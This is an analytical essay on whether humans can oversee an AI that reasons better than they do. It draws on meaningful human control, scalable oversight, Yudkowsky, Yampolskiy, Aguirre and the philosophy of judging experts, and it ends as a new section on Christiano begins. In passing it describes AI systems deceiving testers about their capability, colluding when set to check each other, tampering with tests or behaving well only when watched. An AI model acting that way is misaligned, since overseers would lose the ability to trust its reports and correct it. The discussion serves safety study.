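# Whether humans can oversee an AI whose reasoning exceeds their own

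## The argument and its premises

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, approve or reject its decisions, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that most major AI governance frameworks treat oversight as indispensable, and the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Oversight is easiest to picture when the overseer knows more than the machine, as when a senior translator corrects a rough machine translation. One argument in AI safety holds that once an AI reasons better than any human, nobody can judge its decisions on their merits, so oversight must fail.

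Suppose an official at a river authority must decide whether to approve an AI system's plan for operating thirty dams through the flood season. The plan is to empty one large reservoir in a dry month, when every rule of thumb is to fill it, and to keep two others almost full. She sends it to the best hydrologists in the country. They can follow any single page and find no errors, but none of them can explain why the whole schedule should keep the valley dry, or what would happen if she changed one part of it. The law requires her signature. Her approval may add nothing, but by refusing she may be rejecting a better plan than any human could have made.

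### Meaningful human control

The best-known account of when a signature like hers amounts to control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats widely supported a principle of "meaningful human control", under which humans stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them, but nobody had worked out what the principle required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to do so. It builds on an account of human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobe who cannot step outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, because they see the reason to help but cannot respond to it. A victim of brainwashing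 fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

Carried over to machines, the account becomes two conditions, and a system has to meet both.

Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that if those reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies reliably. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A dam planner could have the same flaw if its good results in every year on record depended on a quirk of the river gauges.

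The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands it, both technically and morally. That same person must understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody is in control, although everyone means well, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon.

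Tracing makes human understanding central to this account. A system could respond to every relevant reason and still not be under meaningful human control, because no human understood it. Including a person in the process is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has very little control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) give the example of a thermometer in *Meaningful human control*. The mercury tracks the temperature, but someone who doesn't know that mercury expands lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

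Tracing requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, but not of the reasons behind each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that humans can keep control without making a new decision just before every attack. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon would still need to know a great deal, including its range and accuracy, whether it can obey the laws of war on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently manage this. The river official might meet the condition without following her plan, provided that she or an engineer knows in which conditions the system's plans hold up and what a failure would do to the valley. It is much less clear whether anybody can know this about a system whose best work they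 cannot follow.

### Reasons, results and sources

The official can assess the reasons for the plan, its result, or its source. To assess the reasons, she weighs the considerations that bear on the plan. If she approves or rejects it because she understands those considerations, she is practising comprehension-based oversight. To assess the result, she looks at what the plan produced or would produce, whatever reasoning led to it. She might run it in a simulator, try it on one tributary, or wait until spring and count the flooded houses. To assess the source, she looks at how reliable the system is. She might check how its last twenty plans turned out, see whether a rival system can find a flaw in this one, or give it test problems with known answers.

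None of these is safe on its own. The plan may exploit an error in the simulator, and a record of twenty mild winters is poor evidence of what will happen in a severe one.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI. The central idea, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), is to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. This help could support any of the three kinds of assessment. An assistant model might break the dam plan into steps the official can weigh for herself, search for storms in which the plan fails, or cross-examine the system that wrote it.

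### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Assessing a decision on its merits requires grasping and weighing the reasons for it about as well as the decider did.
2. The decisions of a superhuman AI rest on reasons that no human can grasp or weigh that well.
3. So no human can assess those decisions on their merits.
4. Oversight requires assessing decisions on their merits.
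5. So human oversight of a superhuman AI fails.

"Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a stated task or, in the most ambitious versions of the argument, at nearly all tasks. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 must accept the conclusion, provided the terms keep the same meaning throughout. But each of these premises has a modest reading that is hard to deny and a strong reading that the conclusion requires, and it is easy to shift from the first to the second.

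Premise 1 ties the skill of judging a decision to the skill of making it, but people can often judge decisions they could not have made. Yampolskiy (2019), who defends the argument's pessimistic conclusion, imagines in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* a chess program that sacrifices its queen and then explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve. Few players would find that sacrifice, but many more could check it once they had the replies in front of them, although with enough branches a patient club player would give up too. Yampolskiy grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, and adds that both could still take far more than the smartest human has. He claims only that this is possible. On the modest reading of premise 1, judging a decision takes some competence, and harder decisions take more.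 To get from there to step 3, one has to show that judging the AI's decisions, as well as making them, takes more competence than any human has.

Premise 1 also treats grasping a reason and weighing it as one ability, though a person can do the first without the second. In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a neural network decides on mortgages using a hundred features of the applicant. A loan officer could understand every feature but could not hold all hundred in mind with their proper weights. An explanation that names only the top two leaves out ninety-eight others that also contributed and could have changed the outcome. The hydrologists have the same problem with their thirty dams. Laying the reasons out page by page helps people grasp them but may do little to help them weigh those reasons.

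Premise 2 needs to specify a domain, because a capability gap, the difference in competence between the AI that decides and the person who oversees it, may be vast in one field and absent in another. The dam planner may be superhuman at hydrology while the official remains the better judge of whether to protect a town by sacrificing three farms. That trade-off is also one of the plan's reasons, and it is the kind of reason the tracking condition concerns. So even if no human can evaluate the plan's hydrology, some could still evaluate its purpose. The argument applies in full only to a system that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, including judgement about human interests. A conclusion about such a system does not extend to systems that surpass humans in only a few domains.

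A system can outperform people and still have reasons they can understand. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it uses a method that schoolchildren learn. Premise 2 therefore needs the further claim that the AI does better by using considerations that people cannot understand, or more considerations than they can take in at once. If it does better by applying familiar considerations with fewer mistakes, a human can still follow its reasoning.

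Premise 4 looks like a definition, and the choice of how to read it probably matters more than any other in the argument. If oversight means comprehension-based oversight, premise 4 is true and step 5 adds nothing to step 3. If oversight means keeping a system's conduct acceptable by whatever means work, then assessing the result or the source might be enough. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often consists of detecting failures, repairing them, or creating incentives to prevent the next one. An official who detects and repairs failures must be able to recognise a flood, but she can do that without understanding the plan. The same paper holds that any oversight meant to prevent failures still requires control. This gives premise 4 back some of its strength, because a failure such as a burst dam is easy to detect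 but very hard to repair.

Political theory offers an example of oversight by source. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. Those people don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its track record. Legislatures treat central banks in roughly this way, monitoring their performance and keeping the ability to take back their powers. Rost thinks that all such arrangements, including Raz's reliance on track records, presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern.

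That last step seems too quick, because people can see whether the valley stayed dry without matching the planner's reasoning. Rost's worry is stronger where results take decades to appear, or where the system helps produce the record people use to judge it. Another of Rost's observations is harder to answer. Legislative review, sanctions and the power to dissolve an institution work as separate checks when the gap is bounded, so one can catch what another misses. But they start to weaken together when the gap is radical, because they all depend on people being able to see what the institution is doing.

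### Gaps in speed, volume and transparency

An AI can be hard to oversee without being any cleverer than its overseer, and writers on the subject often run the causes together.

One premise concerns speed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent systems would take power away from the people who build them. To show why, he imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her fast-growing company, so almost a year passes at the company for each week she experiences. She would lose control even if her staff were only as clever as she is. In another essay, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being a newly created, entirely loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern that has left some notes and can take one question a week. The fern is both slow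 and simple, so this example does not separate a gap in speed from a gap in competence.

The volume of an AI's work can also make it hard to oversee. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. She could judge any one reply, but reviewing all of them would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and periodically checking the overall pattern would be too coarse to catch a breach of confidence. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, inspect the logs afterwards, and revise the rules based on what she finds. This remedy suits her situation because she is competent to do each of those things.

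Opacity can also hinder oversight. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of software that scores job candidates on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in video interviews. Neither the candidate nor the employer gets any explanation of the scores, so the employer cannot assess the software's reasons, though nothing in the case suggests that it judges people better than a recruiter would.

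If the river official has as much time as she wants, only this plan to review, and a complete, readable record of how the system arrived at it, but she and the hydrologists still cannot evaluate the plan, the remaining gap is one of competence. Premises 1 and 2 are only about that gap, so evidence that people fail to oversee fast, busy or opaque systems does not by itself support them. In real deployments, the gaps make one another worse. A person whose competence falls slightly short needs more time for each decision, which a system making thousands of decisions a day does not give her.

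### Who has made the argument

OpenAI popularized the argument in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, or making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Its *The research problem*, which sets out the team's research agenda, argues that people will not be able to reliably evaluate what these systems do on complex tasks because they will not understand it. The example given is an AI that proposes a million lines of very complicated code in a programming language it invented. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code followed instructions or was safe to run.

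With that "so", OpenAI inferred that people who cannot understand the reasons cannot evaluate at all, which is the strong reading of premise 4. But its conclusion was narrower than step 5. It concluded that the training method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would not scale past human judgement. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly, so it depends on their judgement. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to finding other methods within four years. In effect, it accepted the argument for unaided humans and looked for technical ways around premise 4. By December, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) assumed that humans would have to supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

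Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the July announcement lists as a contributor, later wrote a bleaker version in the superalignment chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares people overseeing such systems to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates", which applies premise 2 to every domain. But he also describes the task as handing off trust, and trust depends on assessing the source. He thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee even simple constraints, such as that a system will not lie.

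*AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a different claim that barely depends on premise 1. Yudkowsky argues that no one can inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because the AI searches options that people do not consider and its outputs take effect through a world that people only partly understand. He applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that any such act that humans cannot already perform must draw on facts that the AI knows and they do not. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable" in a way that would make it safe to use.

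Yudkowsky also tries to close the other exits from premise 4. An AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour so as to deceive, even about how capable it is, which spoils assessment of the source by testing. Set one AI to check another, and two sufficiently capable systems may strike a bargain at human expense. To show how a plan can be open to view and still beyond its readers, he imagines giving the correct design of an air conditioner to people of the thirteenth century. They would not see why the air should come out cold, because the device uses regularities of nature that they have not discovered. (They could feel the cold air once somebody built it, though that is little comfort if the device is one that nobody should switch on.)

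Two features of Yudkowsky's case limit how much it supports the five steps. First, he requires a full understanding of *all* the effects of a plan before anyone carries it out, a standard no official meets for an ordinary dam. Second, he remarks that nobody could guarantee such an understanding even when dealing with an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. If that is right, much of the danger he describes comes from the decider's hostility and would exist without a capability gap. He also does not claim a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes him as explaining that by "impossible" he has always meant that he can see no way to do the thing.

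Yampolskiy aims to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense. His 2019 paper has two theses. The first, unexplainability, is that some decisions of an intelligent system cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He supports unexplainability partly with a counting argument. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but lose nothing relevant, so explaining is a form of lossless compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1)), so at least one string of length N has no shorter code of its own. By analogy, some decisions have no faithful explanation shorter than the full model. He also draws support from impossibility results in the theory of computation.

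This argument for premise 2 shows by counting that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that the plans people need to oversee are among them. Also, no human expert meets the demand for complete accuracy. Yampolskiy points out that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, and others still find ways to rely on them as witnesses. An explanation may leave out a great deal and still give an overseer enough to judge by. Yampolskiy therefore needs a reason to insist on perfection. In his 2020 paper, he holds that there is no such thing as partial safety when the existence of humanity is at stake. He deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. He agrees that the easiest case, a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, is fully controllable and explainable.

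Aguirre's *Control Inversion* defines meaningful human control by five properties: comprehensibility, the ability to modify the system's goals, boundaries on its behaviour, the power to override its decisions, and emergency shutdown. Because comprehensibility is one of the five, premise 4 is true by definition, and a superintelligence that nobody can follow is out of control however well it behaves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the same phrase but require someone who understands the system's capabilities and likely effects. A reader who prefers their definition can accept everything Aguirre writes about incomprehensible thought and still deny that humans have lost control. For example, an official who cannot follow the dam plan can still override it when the water starts to rise.

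Only one of Aguirre's three arguments, however, depends on the limits of human understanding. It is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ from humans so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control would be impossible or meaningless. The other two are that control sets people against a faster and more strategic opponent, and that commercial and political races weaken safeguards. Neither needs premise 1 or premise 4, and both could be sound even if the five-step argument failed. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 435* that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety". Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might in theory be possible if developers built it from formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically, and extended its abilities gradually and with extreme care. People who relied on such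 a proof would be trusting a property of the system, and might never understand the reasons for any one of its decisions.

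## Judging an expert without being one

Premise 1, that a judge must understand and weigh the reasons for a decision about as well as whoever made it, applies to human experts as much as to AI. Philosophers have debated it since antiquity, usually with a doctor as the example, and in recent decades psychologists and sociologists have run relevant experiments.

### Doctors, houses and dinners

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias consider whether temperance could be a "science of science", the knowledge only of who knows something and who doesn't. Socrates asks whether someone with this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He says medicine is the science of health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor must check whether what the doctor says and does in cases of health and disease is right. Critias agrees that nobody could do this without knowing medicine, and they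 conclude that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

The reasoning shows that someone with a general talent for spotting knowledge, but no knowledge of medicine, cannot identify a good doctor from what the doctor says. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that the judge must know about as much as the doctor, and Socrates supports it only with a leading question. He treats medical knowledge as something a person either has or lacks, so he never asks what someone with half a medical education could detect. He also considers only the doctor's words and acts, not whether the patients recover.

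Plato is concerned with government as well as medicine. Rulers who could recognise knowledge would hand every task to someone who understood it, and the state would run without error. Socrates then doubts that even this would make people happy. Medicine would still produce health and the pilot would still save lives at sea, but people would also need a knowledge of good and evil for any of it to benefit them. Similarly, if the river official knew for certain that the AI was the best planner available, she would still have to decide whether saving the town was worth losing three farms.

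In *Politics*, Aristotle uses the example of a doctor to discuss whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. One objection is that only someone who could heal a patient can judge the healing, so physicians should answer to physicians and officials to their peers. Aristotle replies that some intelligent people have studied medicine without practising it, and that others credit them with judgement as much as they do the professionals. He adds that a crowd may judge better than a few experts because each member notices a different part. In some arts, he also argues, the user judges the product better than its maker does, as a householder judges a house better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than a carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

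Aristotle's householder can judge the house because he lives in it. He knows whether the rooms are warm and the roof keeps out the rain, but he did not know this before the house was built, and he still does not know whether the foundations would survive an earthquake. The pilot who judges a rudder is himself an expert in steering a ship. These examples show that people who have used a thing can judge it without being able to make it, but not that they can assess the maker's reasons or approve a design before it is built.

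This makes his argument compatible with Plato's, since Socrates was asking how to assess the reasons and the householder assesses the result. Neither philosopher considers a result that nobody could have described beforehand. The point about crowds comes closer to contradicting premise 1, because it would let a group assess reasons that no member could. But Aristotle doubts that it holds for every crowd, and it gives the official limited help, because her hydrologists already work as a group and still cannot explain the dam plan as a whole.

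### Goldman's novice and two experts

The modern discussion starts with a person who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time or ability to become an expert herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such a person's trust is blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, answers that she may still have her own reasons to think one expert has better grounds than the other. Premise 1 could then be true without leaving her helpless, because she would be assessing the experts themselves.

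Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check, from exoteric statements, which she can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether that was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If the same person keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some special knowledge without knowing what it consists of. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

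He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including credentials such as degrees;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that it takes expertise to apply any of these criteria well. He thinks people use them only to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so people who start by trusting the wrong sources will come to trust more wrong ones. His objection is more serious if the expert is a superhuman AI and only similar AIs can challenge it.

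A novice can learn from an argument directly by seeing that its premises are true and support the conclusion, but the official can't do this with the dam plan. Goldman thinks a novice can also learn from how experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice in debating, and Levy expects a well-prepared industry advocate to come across better than a genuine climate scientist who debates badly. Two similar AIs could both answer everything fluently, leaving the official with no difference to judge them by. If one plainly failed to answer the other, she would learn something, and researchers have run experiments on AI debate to find out how much.

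When experts are alike, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a model approves 90% of safe dam plans and 30% of unsafe ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a plan is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so even odds become 3 to 1. If a second model has the same record and its errors are independent, its approval raises the odds to 9 to 1. But if the second model approves whatever the first approves, it will approve the plan whether or not the plan is safe, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many such models the official consults. Goldman proves the general result, using the example of a guru with slavish followers. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

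Copies of one model come close to being such followers, and models trained on much the same text by much the same methods may share many errors. Levy points out that scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and that an outsider cannot tell healthy reliance from groupthink without detailed knowledge of the field. The official, unlike his novice, can give both models old problems with known answers and count how often they fail on the same ones. She still would not know whether they also share errors on problems that no human has solved.

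Meta-experts are harder to replace. A medical board can certify a young doctor because its members have mastered what the doctor has learned, but no human board has mastered what a superhuman AI has learned. If another AI certifies it, someone has to certify that AI too. Goldman suggests that once novices have verified some experts by their results, those experts can vouch for the people they train, who probably have comparable knowledge. Developers might use an older, well-tested model to certify its successor in the same way, but the inference is weak when the successor is built to have much more knowledge.

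An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The official can likewise give less weight to a safety study that the AI's developer paid for. But no declaration of interests will list aims the AI itself may have acquired in training. Outsiders also find it especially hard to notice a bias that runs through a whole field, and the official would have the same problem if every rival AI had been trained in a similar way.

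Track records hold up best, because the official can check them against actual outcomes without relying on another expert. She is also better placed than Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. She can run the planner on fifty past flood seasons and compare its plans with what the river did.

Levy has two good objections to relying on track records. First, a success is poor evidence that the expert's advice was necessary. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic can evidently fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Likewise, a dry valley in spring shows that the dam plan did not fail, but not that emptying the reservoir was necessary. Second, experts may disagree about what the record is. According to one estimate, the 2008 recession may have caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the richer countries,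 yet other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy adds that when a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and resolved the dispute. That explains why track records seldom settle the public controversies he discusses, but most of an overseer's work is different. It includes many decisions whose results anyone can read, and these can build up a record before the hard cases arrive.

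### Knowing a field by talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a modern counterpart to the educated person in Aristotle's example. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is mastery of its language without the ability to do the work. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins and Evans think that it is common and useful, and that managers of scientific projects and many peer reviewers depend on it.

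They tested the idea on Collins himself, who had spent some thirty years studying gravitational-wave physicists but had never worked as one. A specialist in the field set seven questions that required no mathematics. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers, and nine other researchers in the field read both sets and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

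This result would count against premise 1 if the premise meant that only people who can do the work can follow the reasoning. Collins could not have built a detector, but he could reason about detectors well enough to satisfy people who did build them. However, the test was small, involved one unusually well-prepared man, and measured whether he could pass as an expert, not whether he could catch an expert's mistake. Socrates and Critias assumed that a craftsman can at least recognise a fellow craftsman, but here nine craftsmen tried to do so from written answers and none succeeded. An overseer who judges an AI by how well it talks about hydrology should expect to do no better.

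Interactional expertise also needs practitioners who are willing to talk and whom the learner can follow. Collins learned from people whose intelligence was much like his own. If a superhuman planner used concepts that hydrologists lack, people would have to learn them from the planner, which may not be able to explain them in words people understand. Collins and Evans themselves hold that people can reliably judge others in their field who know less than they do, but that judgements of those who know more tend to be unreliable.

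### Whether producing and recognising take the same skill

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made a claim very close to premise 1. They argued that the skills people need to produce good answers are often the same skills they need to recognise them, whether the answers are their own or somebody else's. They gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd.

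Much of this pattern could appear even if poor performers had no special difficulty judging their own performance. Suppose people's guesses about their own rank bore no relation to their scores and averaged the 62nd percentile, because people tend to think themselves a little better than most. The bottom quarter, whose average position is about the 12th percentile, would then overestimate by 50 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate by 26. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised a version of this objection in 2002. They attributed the result to this better-than-average effect combined with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme estimates when the two are imperfectly related. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared the measured and self-assessed intelligence of 929 people using methods designed to avoid the problem,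 and found no sign that low scorers were especially bad at estimating.

The objections do not fully refute the claim. In a follow-up to the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark other people's tests, and the weaker students marked less accurately. This tests premise 1 more directly than the self-estimates do, because it concerns judging others. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and modelled the statistical effects explicitly. In the model that best fitted their data, low performers were still somewhat worse at telling whether an answer was correct.

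These tests hardly measured production, so they can't show whether judging takes as much skill as producing. In the humour study, for example, students rated jokes rather than writing them, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Choosing the right sentence on a grammar test also requires recognising correct grammar, so it is not surprising that people who do it badly also mark answers badly. Kruger and Dunning exempt fields where performance takes more than knowledge, such as basketball, where some people who could never dunk understand the game deeply and work as coaches.

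Mathematics is a purer case because it needs no physical skill. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recounts how nine mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős that nobody had managed to refute. Judging the proof evidently took less expertise than finding it, but all nine had spent years constructing proofs of their own. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, describes a pessimistic view of mathematics education on which students cannot criticise a proof they could not have constructed, and suggests that this depends on the task. Some checks take little effort and are limited in scope, while others demand nearly as much competence as the original work. Levy likewise grants that choosing between rival answers may take less expertise than finding one, since the judge can build on whatever the rivals agree about.

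On this evidence, the modest reading of premise 1 holds up but the strong reading does not, because how competent a judge must be relative to the decider varies greatly between tasks.

### Fields without independent tests

People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning may still have an independent test, meaning a check on the expert's claims that a non-expert can carry out or interpret. Engineering has many such tests, since anyone can see whether a bridge stands. In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) examines fields that have none. He calls a field a cognitive island if people outside it have no test of who is an expert and it has no link to another field that does have such a test. Moral and aesthetic judgement are plausible examples. A reader has no comparable way to check which of two literary critics has the better taste.

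Nguyen thinks outsiders still have some resources for finding good advisers on such islands, although some philosophers had concluded that they can make no use of expert testimony there. But he also describes a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. A person with poor judgement picks a bad teacher, learns from that teacher to judge still worse, and then uses that worse judgement to choose the next one. An official who learned her hydrology from the planner's explanations, and then used it to assess the planner, would risk the same decline, though she could eventually discover her mistakes from how the river behaved.

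Nguyen's account implies that even if an AI surpassed people in every domain, their ability to check it would still vary by domain, because an independent test depends on what outsiders can observe and not on how far ahead the expert is. Someone who knows no astronomy can confirm an eclipse equally well whether a student or the best astronomer alive predicted it. Conversely, a small gap can defeat oversight on an island, as with the two literary critics, who may be only slightly better readers than the person choosing between them.

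The dam plan contains parts of each kind. The official can check the planner's weekly forecasts of water levels against a gauge. Its claim that the valley would survive a once-in-two-hundred-years flood can also be tested, but a twenty-year record has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a flood, and if the claim were false, the flood would destroy the town. The claim that sacrificing three farms is fair has no independent test. That matters less at present, because the official has no reason to think the planner judges fairness better than she does. If she came to believe that it understood fairness better than any human, she would be on an island in Nguyen's sense, and its good results in hydrology would not give her a way to test its judgments about fairness.

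Skill in one area is weaker evidence of skill in another for an AI than for a person. A person who passes hard examinations in hydraulics can usually solve easier related problems, but Osano notes that the reliability of current AI systems in mathematics varies greatly from task to task. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an AI that succeeds on the parts of the work she can test will also succeed on the parts she can't.

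A defender of the absolute view could still reply that a test is independent only while the expert has no power over it. An astronomer cannot arrange an eclipse, but a system more capable than people at nearly everything might influence which tests they run and what their instruments report, or behave well only when it recognises a test, as Yudkowsky feared. This reply is serious, and it is strongest for the kind of system the argument is about. However, the problem it raises is not with premise 1. People would be losing their access to the facts, and the remedy would be to test the planner with gauges it cannot alter and flood seasons it has never seen. Whether people could keep those out of reach of a much more capable system is a security question that the philosophy of expertise cannot settle.

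### Deferring to a better judge

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what a person should do with her own opinion if the tests work and the AI passes them. One answer, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that she should discard it and let the verdict of a reliable AI replace her own reasons, rather than weigh the verdict against them. This view extends to AI an argument about human authorities that goes back to Raz. According to that argument, if somebody is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by following them, and any compromise with your own judgement makes you less accurate.

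Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 95% of the time, a doctor does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI alone will be right on 28.5% of questions and the doctor alone on 3.5%, so they will disagree on 32%. If the doctor always follows the AI, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right only 82.5% of the time. She is right in only about one disagreement in nine, and overriding the AI will improve her accuracy only if she can identify disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right.

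Lange still rejects preemptionism, because he thinks three familiar objections to it become stronger when the authority is an AI. First, a reliable authority can lack a particular fact that the user has, and if an opaque system has an excellent record, users may assume it has already taken that fact into account. Second, people can become entrenched in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and an AI that shapes what they read can deepen this without their noticing. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns others, but AI systems may give no such warning. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing to put in its place, and ends up depending on the system without understanding the case.

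His alternative is to treat the AI's output as a weighty reason among others. In practice the user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been shown to work;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

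As a rule for action, this is closer to preemptionism than the description suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, whatever her own view of the merits. The conditions are best understood as a way to identify the few disagreements in which she may be right.

How well these conditions work depends on whether the official can tell when they hold. She could learn from test results where the planner has been validated, and notice that nobody has tried it on a river that freezes. She could find recurring errors wherever results are easy to read. A comparably reliable authority will be harder to find, because no human qualifies once the planner is superhuman, and a similar AI may share its blind spots. Her independent reasons could be very valuable when they concern local facts, such as a sluice gate that jammed yesterday. But she needs some idea of what the planner has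 considered, and Lange's own objection was that opaque systems tempt people to assume the systems have considered everything.

An official who applied the four conditions competently would approve most plans without knowing whether they were good on their merits, so she would not be practising comprehension-based oversight. If premise 4 requires that knowledge, she is no longer overseeing. But she would still be assessing the source, and she would know the system's limits in the way the tracing condition requires. It seems reasonable to call this oversight as long as she can detect the conditions in practice and her refusal stops the plan. If she never finds that the conditions hold, either the planner is excellent or she cannot see its failures, and no one could tell which from her approvals.

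Lange argues that his account gives an epistemic reason to keep humans in control, because somebody has to notice when deference is no longer justified. He also argues that having to watch for this will maintain their skills. Neither conclusion follows automatically. Software could compare this year's river with the planner's test conditions, perhaps more reliably than a person could. And an official who defers nineteen times out of twenty gets little practice at the work she would need to do on the twentieth. Lange concedes that few current systems meet the standards for deference, but he says some come close, including narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation.

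The official can use the four conditions to decide when to stop trusting the AI, but she still has thirty dams to operate. The AI's plan for a frozen river may go beyond anything it has shown it can do and still be better than the old rule of thumb. She can safely refuse the plan only if she has another one that she has better reason to trust.

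## Judging results when the means cannot be followed

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large share of what the AI could do.

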